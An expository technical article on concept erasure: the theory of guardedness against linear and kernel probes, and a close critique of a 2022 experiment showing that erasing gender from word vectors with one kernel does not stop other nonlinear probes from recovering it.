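# Why erasing a concept against one nonlinear probe may not stop other nonlinear probes from recovering it

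## What it means to erase a concept against a probe

Concept erasure edits a neural network's internal representations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen property, or concept, from them. A representation is the vector of numbers by which a model encodes a word, a text or an image. The concept can be any labeled property, such as the gender of the person a text describes. The eraser is the function that maps the original vector to the edited one, and a probe is a classifier trained to predict the concept from original or edited vectors. Other names for a probe in the literature are "adversary" and "attacker".

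Most of the experiments concern gender in text, and two datasets recur. One is a set of GloVe vectors, which represent single words, with labels for words that lean male or female. The other, Bias in Bios, contains short biographies from the web, labeled with each person's gender and occupation. Researchers usually run each biography through BERT, an early language model, and keep one vector for the whole text. Gender is easy to predict from both datasets. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small neural networks as probes and measured 100% accuracy on the GloVe words and 99.4% on the biographies. The chance level, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, was 50% for the words and 53.5% for the biographies. An ideal eraser for the biographies would reduce every probe's accuracy on gender to 53.5% and leave occupation as easy to predict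 as before.

People erase concepts for fairness, privacy and the causal analysis of models. For fairness, a classifier that sorts biographies by profession should not rely on gender. Privacy matters because hospitals increasingly share vectors computed from medical images instead of the images themselves. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a recipient who is allowed to use chest X-ray vectors to detect a collapsed lung but could also infer from them that a patient had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. In causal analysis, researchers remove a concept from a network's activations and observe whether its behaviour changes. These purposes need different levels of protection. A company that trains its own linear classifier on edited vectors knows what kind of model will use them, whereas a hospital that releases vectors cannot control what the recipient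 trains.

### Guardedness and families of probes

The formal notion of success is guardedness, which Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, defined relative to a family of probes, and which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, restated for general losses. Let $X$ be the representation, $Z$ the concept and $r$ the eraser. Choose a probe family $\mathcal{V}$, for example all linear classifiers, that includes the constant guesses, and choose a loss $L$ that penalises wrong predictions. Guardedness against $\mathcal{V}$ holds when

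$$\inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(r(X)), Z)\big] \;=\; \inf_{b} \mathbb{E}\big[L(b, Z)\big].$$

The left side is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach using the edited vector. The right side is the lowest loss of a constant guess $b$, which ignores the vector. When the two sides are equal, no probe in the family can use the vector to do better than a constant guess under that loss.

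Whether a concept counts as erased depends on the loss as well as the probe family. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a probe on balanced data that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half. If that probability is 0.51, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.673, against 0.693 for a constant guess. A test that tolerates a small gap in loss would therefore count the concept as erased, even though the probe's accuracy is 100%. To address this, they add a second definition based on accuracy.

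Protection against a family of probes also protects against any smaller family it contains. Suppose that every probe in $\mathcal{V}$ also belongs to $\mathcal{W}$. The best probe in $\mathcal{W}$ does at least as well as the best in $\mathcal{V}$, which does at least as well as a constant. If the best probe in $\mathcal{W}$ only equals the constant, then so does the best in $\mathcal{V}$. But protection against $\mathcal{V}$ does not guarantee protection against $\mathcal{W}$, because $\mathcal{W}$ may contain probes outside $\mathcal{V}$ that do better than the constant.

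Erasing a concept against one family of probes also doesn't guarantee erasure against a family that only partly overlaps with it. Suppose vectors have three coordinates and gender affects only the third. Probes that read only the first two coordinates all fail to recover gender, but probes that read the last two can succeed, even though both families include every probe that reads only the second coordinate. An eraser's designer who has defeated one nonlinear family therefore needs to prove that it contains the other family, or test the eraser against that other family, before claiming that the erasure holds there too.

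### The LEACE theorem

For linear probes there is an exact answer. Belrose and colleagues proved that guardedness against all linear probes, under every convex loss, holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the concept:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(X) \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[r(X)] \quad \text{for every } z.$$

An equivalent condition is that no coordinate of the edited vector has any covariance with the concept label.

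One half of the proof shows that, under a convex loss, no linear probe can beat the best constant guess if the biographies of women and men have the same mean vector. A linear probe predicts $b + Wx$ from a vector $x$. With a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is never below the loss at their average (Jensen's inequality). So the probe's average loss on the women's biographies is at least the loss it would incur by giving all of them its average prediction. Because the probe is linear, that prediction is $b + W\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean vector of the women's biographies. The same holds for the men. If the two means are equal, both bounds use the same prediction, so the probe does no better than guessing $b + W\mu$ for every biography.

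For the converse, consider a binary concept with probability $p$ and group means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. At the best constant predictor, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the probe's weights is $-p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. If the means differ, giving the probe a small weight in the direction $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss, so guardedness fails.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) meets this condition while moving the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, finds the directions that correlate with the concept, removes each vector's component along them, and undoes the rescaling. For a binary concept, it removes at most one direction. After LEACE edited the BERT vectors of the biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from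 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often it recognised their true profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

The guarantee has limits even for linear probes. He and colleagues note that it holds on the data used to fit the eraser but may not hold on new data, and that a linear score can still help rank people by the concept when the means are equal. For example, suppose a one-dimensional feature is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1 for women, and −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1 for men. Both means are zero, so logistic regression with unlimited data makes the same guess for everyone. Yet the rule "positive means woman" is right 90% of the time. The theorem allows this because it covers convex losses, and the number of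 wrong answers is not a convex loss.

### What equal means leave in place

A nonlinear probe can recover gender even when no linear probe can. Suppose that after erasure each biography has two coordinates. Women's biographies are split equally between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the XOR (exclusive or) pattern. Both group means are (0, 0), so linear guardedness holds. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a probe that can multiply them classifies every biography correctly. Linear guardedness also holds if the two genders form concentric rings, but a nonlinear probe can then determine gender from the distance to their shared centre.

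Ravfogel and colleagues use such a four-cluster pattern to show how little nonlinearity a probe needs. A linear classifier with four output classes can identify the quadrant a point lies in, and the quadrant determines the gender. They then tested this on BERT vectors of the biographies, after applying an eraser that blocks linear probes. They trained two linear classifiers in sequence, the first assigning each biography to one of several arbitrary classes and the second predicting gender from the class. Four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. Such a pair amounts to a very small neural network, so even a probe that small can recover gender from real data after linear erasure.

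### Kernels and the probes built from them

The product $x_1 x_2$ in the four-point example is a feature, a number computed from the vector's coordinates. A feature map turns each vector into a longer list of features, and a linear probe on that list is a nonlinear probe on the original vector. For two coordinates, the degree-2 polynomial map yields six features: a constant, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1 x_2$, up to scaling.

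Writing out the features becomes impractical as their number grows, but many linear methods only need inner products between pairs of vectors. A kernel is a similarity function $\kappa(x, y)$ that gives the inner product $\Phi(x)^\top \Phi(y)$ for some feature map $\Phi$ without computing the features themselves. A kernel probe scores a new vector by summing its similarities to the training vectors, each multiplied by a learned weight. This works even when there are infinitely many features, as with the Gaussian kernel.

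The table lists the kernels that matter most here, with the formulas used in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022). The last column applies each kernel to the four points above. The score of the woman's point (1, 1) is its total similarity to the two women's points minus its total similarity to the two men's points.

| Probe | Kernel $\kappa(x, y)$ | Score of (1, 1) |
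|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x^\top y$ | 0 |
| Polynomial, degree $d$ | $(\gamma x^\top y + \alpha)^d$ | 8, with $d=2$, $\gamma=\alpha=1$ |
| Gaussian (RBF) | $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert_2^2)$ | 0.40, with $\gamma = 1/4$ |
| Laplace | $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert_1)$ | 0.15, with $\gamma = 1/4$ |

The other woman's point gets the same score and the men's points get the negative of that score, so every kernel in the table except the linear one separates the groups. The Gaussian kernel measures closeness by squared straight-line distance, and the Laplace kernel measures it by the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. In both, gamma controls how fast similarity falls as two points move apart.

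The remaining probe, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small neural network that learns its own features in one or more hidden layers instead of using a fixed kernel. Two hidden units are enough for the four points. One outputs $x_1 + x_2$ when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for $-x_1 - x_2$. Their outputs add up to 2 for each woman and 0 for each man.

Whether one of these families contains another depends on the kernels and their settings. Multiplying out the degree-2 polynomial kernel shows that its features include the plain coordinates whenever $\alpha$ is positive, so its family contains every linear probe. When $\alpha = 0$, only products of coordinates remain, and the family no longer contains every linear probe unless some coordinate has the same value in every vector. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that changing the kernel or its settings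 changes the feature map, and they found in 2022 that protection against one kernel did not transfer to others.

The LEACE theorem extends to any feature map $\Phi$ with finite averages. Guardedness against probes linear in these features holds exactly when the average of $\Phi(r(X))$ is the same for every value of the concept. For the degree-2 polynomial kernel with positive $\alpha$, this means equal means and equal averages of all squares and pairwise products. An eraser that made these averages equal would defeat the polynomial probe on the four-point pattern. But it could still leave data like the one-dimensional example with values 1 and −9, where women and men have the same mean and the same variance, 9. The average cubes are −72 and 72, so a degree-3 probe can tell the groups apart.

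### Independence

The condition that defeats every probe is independence, under which the edited vector has the same distribution for every value of the concept:

$$P(r(X) \in S \mid Z = z) = P(r(X) \in S) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ and every region } S.$$

Erasing a concept against every probe requires $r(X)$ and $Z$ to be independent, which means that their mutual information is zero. Seeing the edited vector then doesn't change the odds on the concept, and neither does any computation on the vector. If independence fails, the edited vectors of women fall into some region more often than those of men, and a probe that checks for that region has a lower squared error than any constant prediction. The probe may not have a higher accuracy, however. If 90% of people share one label, the vector can shift the odds for every person and still leave the majority label as the best guess for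 each of them.

With a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian, two groups have the same average features only if they have the same distribution, so equal averages across concept groups imply independence. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, state the condition using pairs of witness functions, one of the edited vector and one of the concept. The vector and the concept are independent when no pair drawn from characteristic kernels is correlated. The features must be computed from the edited vector itself. An eraser that maps a vector to features and only edits those linearly protects only against linear probes on the edited features, as Akbari and colleagues note, and a further nonlinear step may make the concept recoverable again. In any finite sample, a sufficiently jagged witness function will show a correlation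 even between independent variables. Practical tests therefore restrict the search to smooth functions, so they can miss a dependence that is not smooth.

In principle, a vector could be statistically dependent on a concept even though no feasible probe could recover the concept from it. Belrose and colleagues mention the extreme case in which the vector encodes the concept cryptographically.

An eraser can also achieve independence trivially, by mapping every biography to the same vector. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) therefore defines perfect nonlinear guardedness by two requirements. The erased vector must have zero mutual information with the concept, and it must keep as much information about the original vector as any representation independent of the concept could. The paper's guarantees assume that everything worth keeping is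 independent of the concept, which is not true of the biographies. The share of women differs between professions, so a vector from which a probe can read the profession exactly also carries some information about gender.

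## The 2022 experiment that tested transfer between kernels

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether one well-chosen kernel captures everything a word vector holds about gender. If it did, an edit made with that kernel would stop every other type of probe too. Their paper, *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, also circulates as *Kernelized Concept Erasure*.

They call the idea the exhaustive RKHS hypothesis, after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of features that belongs to a kernel. The hypothesis is that at least one kernel can be used to edit vectors so that no nonlinear probe of any type can recover gender from them. One successful probe rules out a candidate kernel, so the researchers built erasers from several kernels and tried to recover gender from each set of edited vectors with all of the kernels and with an MLP.

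### The words and their labels

The experiment used GloVe vectors with 300 numbers per word. The labels come from an earlier study of linear erasure, *Null It Out* (2020). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", measured how far each of the 150,000 most common words lies along that difference, and kept the 7,500 words furthest towards each end. The 2022 experiment divided these 15,000 words into 7,350 for training, 3,150 for evaluation during training and 4,500 for testing, and scaled every vector to length 1.

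The experiment labeled each word male or female by its position along one direction of the same space that the eraser edits, rather than by human judgment, so a linear probe can reproduce the label almost by construction. Before any editing, accuracy was above 99% with every kernel, including the linear one. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had already warned that this direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. They examined vectors from which other methods had removed the direction and found that words such as "receptionist" and "captain" still grouped with words of the same implicit gender. A nonlinear probe that succeeds after erasure probably uses traces of this kind in the rest of the vector.

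### The erasure game in kernel space

The eraser is a kernel version of R-LACE, a linear method that Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, formulated as a minimax game:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n} \ell\big(y_n,\; g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\big).$$

Here $x_n$ is a word's vector, $y_n$ its label, $\theta$ the weights of a linear probe, and $g^{-1}$ the function that turns the probe's score into a prediction. $P$ is an orthogonal projection that deletes a fixed number of directions. Training alternates between changing $\theta$ to lower the loss and changing $P$ to raise it.

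The search over $P$ is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set, the Fantope, which contains all such averages. Its members are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. After each change to $P$, the algorithm moves $P$ to the nearest matrix in the Fantope, and at the end it rounds $P$ to a projection. On the GloVe words, deleting a single direction reduced a linear probe's accuracy to almost 50%, but a Gaussian-kernel probe and an MLP with 128 hidden units still exceeded 90%.

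The kernel version replaces each vector $x_n$ with its features $\Phi(x_n)$. There may be infinitely many features, but the authors prove that both the deleted direction $w$ and the probe's weights can be restricted to weighted sums of the training words' features without changing the value of the game at any optimum it attains:

$$w = \sum_n \alpha_n \Phi(x_n), \qquad \theta = \sum_n \beta_n \Phi(x_n).$$

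Let $k(z)$ be the list of similarities between a word $z$ and the training words, and $K$ the matrix of similarities among the training words. After the edit, the probe's score for $z$ is

$$\beta^\top k(z) \;-\; \frac{\alpha^\top k(z)}{\alpha^\top K \alpha}\,\beta^\top K \alpha .$$

The first term is the score of an ordinary kernel probe, and the second subtracts the deleted direction's contribution to that score. Computing both terms requires only kernel values.

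For 7,350 training words, $K$ has about 54 million entries. To reduce computation, the experiment used the Nyström approximation, which selects 1,024 landmark points and describes each word by 1,024 numbers computed from its similarities to them. The inner product of two words' lists approximates their kernel value. This turns the kernel game into an ordinary linear game on vectors of length 1,024, which was solved with the R-LACE procedure, deleting one direction. Training ran for 35,000 batches of 256 words, and the experiment kept the projection that most reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the evaluation words.

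This stage worked, since a new linear classifier trained on the edited features reached 50.59% accuracy, against a chance level of 50.58%. Deleting only one direction doesn't limit the erasure here, because for a binary concept that is enough to make the two groups' average features equal.

### From edited features back to word vectors

The edited features cannot be used as ordinary word vectors, and a probe with a different kernel cannot be applied to them directly. The next step was therefore to look for pre-images, which are vectors of 300 numbers whose kernel features match the edited ones.

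An exact pre-image, meaning a word vector whose features equal the edited ones, may not exist. With the Gaussian kernel, for example, the similarity of any vector to itself is 1, so every word vector's features have length 1. Deleting a nonzero component makes the features shorter, so no word vector can match them exactly. With this kernel, an exact pre-image exists only for words that the edit leaves unchanged.

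As an approximation, the authors trained an MLP $f$ to map the original vector $x_n$ to a vector whose Nyström features $\tilde\Phi(f(x_n))$ are close to the edited features $P\tilde\Phi(x_n)$. The network has two hidden layers, of 512 and 300 units, and a skip connection that adds the original vector to the output, so it only has to learn the change. The authors thought this sensible because gender is a small part of what a word vector encodes.

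The average relative error of the match was 1.81%, with a range from 0.45% to 7.94%. These errors may still be large compared with what the edit was meant to remove. With gamma at 0.1, the Gaussian similarity between any two vectors of length 1 is at least $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67, so all the differences between words, including gender, make up at most a third of the features' average squared length. The paper does not report how much of this is due to gender, so the network may pass this check and still leave gender in the vector.

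The authors built 31 erasers. Of these, 18 used polynomial kernels, three Gaussian, three Laplace, one linear and four the sigmoid kernel, $\tanh(\gamma x^\top y + \alpha)$. The other two used mixtures of kernels, one with equal weights and one with weights that an algorithm called EasyMKL learned to help predict gender. The authors ran each eraser four times from different random starts.

### Recovery with the eraser's own kernel

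In the first test, the probe used the same kernel and settings as the eraser. The probes were support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two groups using the boundary with the widest margin. They used the exact kernel instead of the Nyström approximation. Averaged over settings, accuracy on the edited test words was 49% for the sigmoid kernel and the equal mixture, 54% for the linear kernel, 59% for the polynomial, 69% for the Gaussian and the learned mixture, and 75% for the Laplace. The authors concluded that they had protected against most of the kernels, but not all.

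The individual results vary widely around the averages. The appendix gives the result for each setting, and the table below shows how accuracy changes as gamma rises. The polynomial rows use $\alpha = 1$, and a dash marks an untested setting.

| Kernel of eraser and probe | $\gamma = 0.05$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.15$ | $\gamma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 49% | 49% | 54% | – |
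| Polynomial, degree 3 | 49% | 65% | 92% | – |
| Gaussian | – | 49% | 68% | 89% |
| Laplace | – | 62% | 77% | 88% |

Protection weakens steadily as gamma grows. The Gaussian average of 69% includes one eraser whose own probe fails completely and another whose own probe recovers gender for nearly 90% of words. The polynomial average likewise combines about 51% for degree 2 with about 68% for degree 3. A higher degree and a larger gamma both give more influence to the nonlinear part of the kernel, so the method probably stopped probes that used its own kernel only when that kernel was close to linear. This is an inference from the appendix, not a claim made in the paper.

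Some leakage also arises between the edited features, where accuracy was 50.59%, and the pre-images, where it was often much higher. With the linear kernel, the likely source is the pre-image network. An exact pre-image exists in that case, namely the original vector with one direction deleted, and 1,024 Nyström features are more than enough to represent 300 dimensions. Yet the linear probe still reached 54%, whereas R-LACE, which uses no network, reduced its accuracy to almost 50%. With the other kernels, the Nyström approximation may add to the leakage. Both the approximation and the pre-image step plausibly become harder as gamma rises, because a narrower kernel spreads the words over more dimensions of feature space, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

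### Recovery with other probes

The transfer test used one fixed setting for each type of probe and applied it to the output of all 31 erasers. The polynomial probe had degree 3, gamma 0.5 and $\alpha$ 0.3. The Gaussian and Laplace probes had gamma 0.3, and the sigmoid probe had gamma 0.01 and $\alpha$ 0. The MLP had one hidden layer of 128 units. The table gives accuracy on gender, averaged over the settings of each eraser.

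| Eraser's kernel | Polynomial probe | Gaussian probe | Laplace probe | Linear probe | Sigmoid probe | Learned mixture | Equal mixture | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 98% | 96% | 93% | 55% | 49% | 98% | 49% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 98% | 96% | 93% | 59% | 49% | 98% | 49% | 97% |
| Laplace | 98% | 96% | 94% | 61% | 49% | 98% | 59% | 97% |
| Linear | 98% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 49% | 98% | 49% | 97% |
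| Sigmoid | 98% | 93% | 89% | 65% | 49% | 97% | 64% | 97% |
| Learned mixture | 98% | 96% | 94% | 57% | 49% | 98% | 49% | 97% |
| Equal mixture | 98% | 96% | 94% | 58% | 49% | 98% | 49% | 97% |

The MLP recovered gender with 97% accuracy from the output of every eraser. Polynomial probes reached 98%, even when the eraser had also used a polynomial kernel, but averaged 59% when their settings matched the eraser's. The authors conclude that protection doesn't carry over even within one type of kernel once the settings change. They did find that protection transferred to the sigmoid probe, and partially to the linear one.

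The choice of eraser hardly mattered. Leaving out the sigmoid eraser's row and the columns for the linear probe and the equal mixture, no column varies by more than about a point. The results for linear erasure are almost identical to those for polynomial and Gaussian erasure. So against the probes that succeeded, erasing gender with a nonlinear kernel seems to have given no more protection than deleting one direction from the original vectors.

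The unmatched probes were always more nonlinear than the matched ones, which makes the contrast between their results harder to interpret. The Gaussian erasers used gamma between 0.1 and 0.2, and the transfer probe used 0.3. The polynomial erasers used at most 0.15, and the transfer probe used 0.5. Matched probes had already become much more successful as gamma rose. A degree-3 polynomial probe with gamma 0.15 recovered gender with 88% to 93% accuracy from vectors edited with its own settings, so the 98% accuracy at gamma 0.5 may reflect a stronger probe as much as a failure to transfer.

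The paper does not report how the matched Gaussian probe, with gamma 0.1, scores on the vectors edited by the linear eraser, which would help settle the matter. If it also scored 49% there, the eraser's Gaussian kernel would not explain the probe's failure on the Gaussian-edited vectors. The paper has strong evidence that none of the 31 erasers removed gender, since the MLP recovered gender after every one. It has much weaker evidence that the method first achieved real protection against a strongly nonlinear kernel and then lost it when the probe changed.

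### Probes that score 49%

Many entries in the results are exactly 49%, with no variation between runs. That is slightly below the chance level of 50.58% reported for the edited features. A probe that gives every word the same label would produce this pattern if the more common label among the training words were slightly less common among the test words. The score could mean that gender is absent or that the probe was too constrained to find it.

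The authors were surprised that the sigmoid probe did worse than the linear one, but its settings may explain why. For vectors of length 1, $0.01\,x^\top y$ lies between −0.01 and 0.01, where the tanh function is nearly linear. The sigmoid probe therefore acts as a linear probe whose similarities are 100 times smaller. SVM training penalises large weights, and smaller similarities require larger weights to reach the same score, so the penalty has far more effect. Such a probe could easily miss the weak linear signal that let the ordinary linear probe reach 54% to 65%.

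The equal mixture is a clearer case. Adding kernels combines their features, so a probe that uses the sum can in principle use only the features from the strong kernels. The learned mixture did reach 97% or 98%, but the equal mixture stayed at 49% after five of the seven kinds of erasure. This suggests poor fitting, unless the kernels in the mixture had much weaker settings than those that succeeded alone. Either way, its 49% in the matched test, which tied for the lowest score, is poor evidence of protection.

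The result for the Gaussian probe with gamma 0.1 is suspect too. Because the Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every gamma and the MLP was right for 97% of the words, the average Gaussian features of the two genders must have differed. Some Gaussian probe with gamma 0.1 could have used that difference, given enough data and a light enough penalty on its weights. The paper lists kernel settings for its SVMs but not the strength of this penalty. It shows that one fitted probe with gamma 0.1 failed, which does not establish guardedness against the whole Gaussian family.

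High accuracy before erasure does not prove that a probe is strong enough to find what remains afterward. Every kernel exceeded 99% on the original vectors, but the groups there were clearly separated along a single direction, which even a heavily constrained probe can find. Erasure removes that signal, so the probe has to find a different one. In the 2020 study *Null It Out*, an MLP recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after linear erasure, but a footnote reports that a Gaussian-kernel SVM did no better than chance on the same vectors. Testing only the SVM would have wrongly suggested that the erasure worked against nonlinear probes.

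### Word meaning, bias and professions

The experiment also tested whether erasure damaged other information in the word vectors. SimLex-999 is a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The correlation between these ratings and the similarity of the word vectors was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 afterwards, depending on the kernel. R-LACE had produced a similar change, from 0.399 to 0.392. The nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words also changed little under the polynomial eraser. Those of "boat" were still "cruise", "ship" and "fishing", while those of "gender" went from "sexual", "male" and "age" to "male", "differences" and "age".

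The authors take this as evidence that the method removes gender without harming other information. But the results would be the same if the pre-image network had barely moved the vectors, and the MLP's success makes that explanation hard to dismiss.

They also measured bias more directly with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures, for example, whether men's first names lie closer to scientific terms, relative to artistic ones, than women's first names do. For science and art, the size of the association, $d$, fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on the kernel, with p-values of 0.08 or 0.09. Tests on career and family words and on mathematics and art words gave similar reductions. About half of the original association remained, and the p-values were only a little above the usual threshold of 0.05.

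Linear erasure did as well as any nonlinear kernel on this test, with a $d$ of 0.74. The paper concludes that a bias test and a probe can detect different manifestations of a concept, and that anyone who uses erasure to reduce bias should measure more than one. The kernels may tie because WEAT averages cosine similarities over lists of words. Once every vector has length 1, the test measures the inner product of two differences: the average man's name minus the average woman's name, and the average science word minus the average art word. Apart from a scaling factor, the result depends only on these averages. Linear erasure targets differences between averages, so a nonlinear eraser has little left to improve.

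The last check applied only the Gaussian eraser to BERT vectors of the biographies in Bias in Bios. A linear classifier's accuracy on professions fell from 76.93% to 74.19%. The paper concludes that most information about profession is separate from the gender information removed. But it gives no gender accuracy for the edited vectors, so readers cannot tell how well the eraser hid gender in return for the loss of 2.7 points. In the R-LACE experiments, linear erasure of one direction had reduced accuracy on professions far less, from 79.14% to 78.86%, while a linear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 99.32% to 52.48%. This comparison is rough because the starting accuracies differ.

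### The single-kernel hypothesis after the experiment

Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the exhaustive RKHS hypothesis and that protecting against a diverse set of nonlinear probes is still an open problem. In the published abstract, they also call the usual division between linear and nonlinear models "overly simplistic", because no single kernel space they tried contained all the information about gender.

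Testing a few kernels cannot refute the claim that some suitable kernel exists, and theory gives some support to that claim for characteristic kernels. If pre-images could match the edited Gaussian-kernel features exactly, the edited vectors would be independent of gender. But exact pre-images do not exist for the words that the edit changes. Leaving the edit in feature space doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Akbari and colleagues point out, linear erasure there yields independence only if the kernel's features follow an approximately Gaussian distribution. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this way of building an eraser than against the existence of a suitable kernel.

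The experiment is also narrow in scope. It tested transfer for only one binary concept, gender, in vectors of single words, with labels computed from those same vectors. The authors name the treatment of gender as binary as a major limitation. They deleted only one direction in each kernel space. Deleting more might have made gender harder for the MLP and the other kernels to recover, while also removing some of the vectors' meaning, but the experiment did not measure that trade-off.

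Later researchers still considered the problem unsolved. In 2025 Saillenfest and Lemberger wrote that nonlinear erasure "remains largely an open problem", and in 2026 Simai and colleagues judged that earlier nonlinear methods gave only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

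## How the choice of kernel decides what a probe can find

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to kernels having different features, so removing gender from one kernel's features need not remove it from another's. On this account, a probe recovers gender because it can compute functions of the word vector that the eraser's kernel cannot. This is true for some pairs of kernels, but kernels of the same type with different settings can often compute exactly the same functions. They differ in how large the probe's weights must be to do so.

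### Polynomial kernels with different settings

Multiplying out the degree-3 kernel gives

$$(\gamma x^\top y + \alpha)^3 = \alpha^3 + 3\alpha^2\gamma\,(x^\top y) + 3\alpha\gamma^2\,(x^\top y)^2 + \gamma^3\,(x^\top y)^3 .$$

The power $(x^\top y)^k$ is itself a kernel, and its features are the products of $k$ coordinates. Its coefficient in the whole kernel is therefore the weight given to features of degree $k$. For any positive $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, all four weights are positive, so a probe can compute any polynomial of degree three or less.

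Ravfogel and colleagues say that even the linear kernel's features are not a subset of the degree-2 kernel's features. This is true only when $\alpha = 0$, and every polynomial kernel in the experiment had an $\alpha$ of at least 0.3.

Exact erasure would therefore transfer between settings. If an eraser gave the edited vectors of the two genders the same average features under one degree-3 setting, every polynomial of degree three or less would have the same average in both groups. No degree-3 probe with any other setting could then beat a constant guess under a convex loss. So when a degree-3 probe succeeds against a degree-3 eraser, the reason cannot be that the eraser's kernel lacked features the probe uses. Either the erasure was inexact, or the probe that shared the eraser's settings was too weak to find what remained.

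The weights show how much weaker that probe could be. The table compares one of the eraser's settings with the polynomial probe's setting in the transfer test. The last two columns give the result of a calculation about penalised fitting, which is explained below.

| Degree | Weight, $\gamma=0.05$, $\alpha=1$ | Weight, $\gamma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.3$ | Signal fitted, $\gamma=0.05$ | Signal fitted, $\gamma=0.5$ |
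|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.027 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 91% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.0075 | 0.225 | 33% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.125 | 0.8% | 89% |

The two kernels give linear features almost the same weight, but the second gives 30 times as much weight to products of two coordinates and 1,000 times as much to products of three.

### How a penalty turns a small weight into a blind spot

The SVM's penalty on large weights limits how far a probe can make up for small features. SVM training minimises

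$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + C\sum_n \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_n(\theta^\top\Phi(x_n) + b)\big),$$

where the labels $y_n$ are 1 and −1, $b$ is a constant without a penalty, and a smaller $C$ makes large weights more expensive relative to mistakes. Define the cost of a function as the smallest $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ that produces it. If a kernel gives degree $k$ the weight $w_k$, the cost of a function of that degree is proportional to $1/w_k$. A linear function that costs 1 under the plain linear kernel costs about 7 under either setting in the table. A cubic function that costs 1 under the kernel $(x^\top y)^3$ costs 8,000 under the first setting and 8 under the second.

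Ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, makes the effect easy to calculate. Take one feature of each degree, uncorrelated with the others and with variance 1 before weighting. If the label contains some amount of the degree-$k$ feature, the fitted probe reproduces a fraction

$$\frac{w_k}{w_k + \lambda}$$

of it. The table uses $\lambda = 0.015$. Both probes fit about 90% of a linear signal, but the first fits only a third of a quadratic signal and less than 1% of a cubic one. It could compute any cubic polynomial in principle, yet after fitting it is nearly linear.

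The contrast is probably sharper for real word vectors. A vector with 300 coordinates has 45,150 distinct products of two coordinates and about 4.5 million products of three. For a vector of length 1, the kernel spreads each degree's weight over all the products of that degree, so an individual nonlinear feature is even smaller.

The same weights affect the eraser. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1$, the cubic features of a word vector of length 1 make up about 0.01% of the squared length of all its features, and the quadratic ones about 0.65%. An eraser could therefore leave the cubic features unchanged and still produce a close match in this space. The pre-image networks had errors of 0.45% or more, so a good reported match does not show that they edited the cubic features.

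### Gaussian kernels of different widths

A Gaussian kernel has features of every degree, but the set of functions it allows depends on gamma. In *An explicit description of the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2006) proved that a narrower Gaussian kernel allows every function that a wider one allows. If the vectors fill some region of space, the narrower kernel also allows functions that the wider one does not. Their $\sigma$ is an inverse width, with $\gamma = \sigma^2$, so raising gamma narrows the kernel and enlarges the set of functions.

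In the transfer test, the probe's gamma of 0.3 was larger than that of every Gaussian eraser, so nesting did not guarantee that the erasers would defeat it. The guarantee covers only probes with the same or a smaller gamma, so an eraser that defeated all probes with gamma 0.3 would also have defeated all those with gamma 0.1.

Nesting has little practical value if the functions need very long weight vectors under the narrower kernel. Steinwart and colleagues show that moving from $\gamma_1$ to a larger $\gamma_2$, which narrows the kernel, can multiply the length of the weight vector by up to $(\gamma_2/\gamma_1)^{d/4}$ in $d$ dimensions, and that this bound is exact when the vectors fill a region. For 300 dimensions and a change from 0.1 to 0.3, the factor is about $6 \times 10^{35}$. A penalty on the length of the weight vector would prevent a probe with the narrower kernel from learning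 a function that required such an increase.

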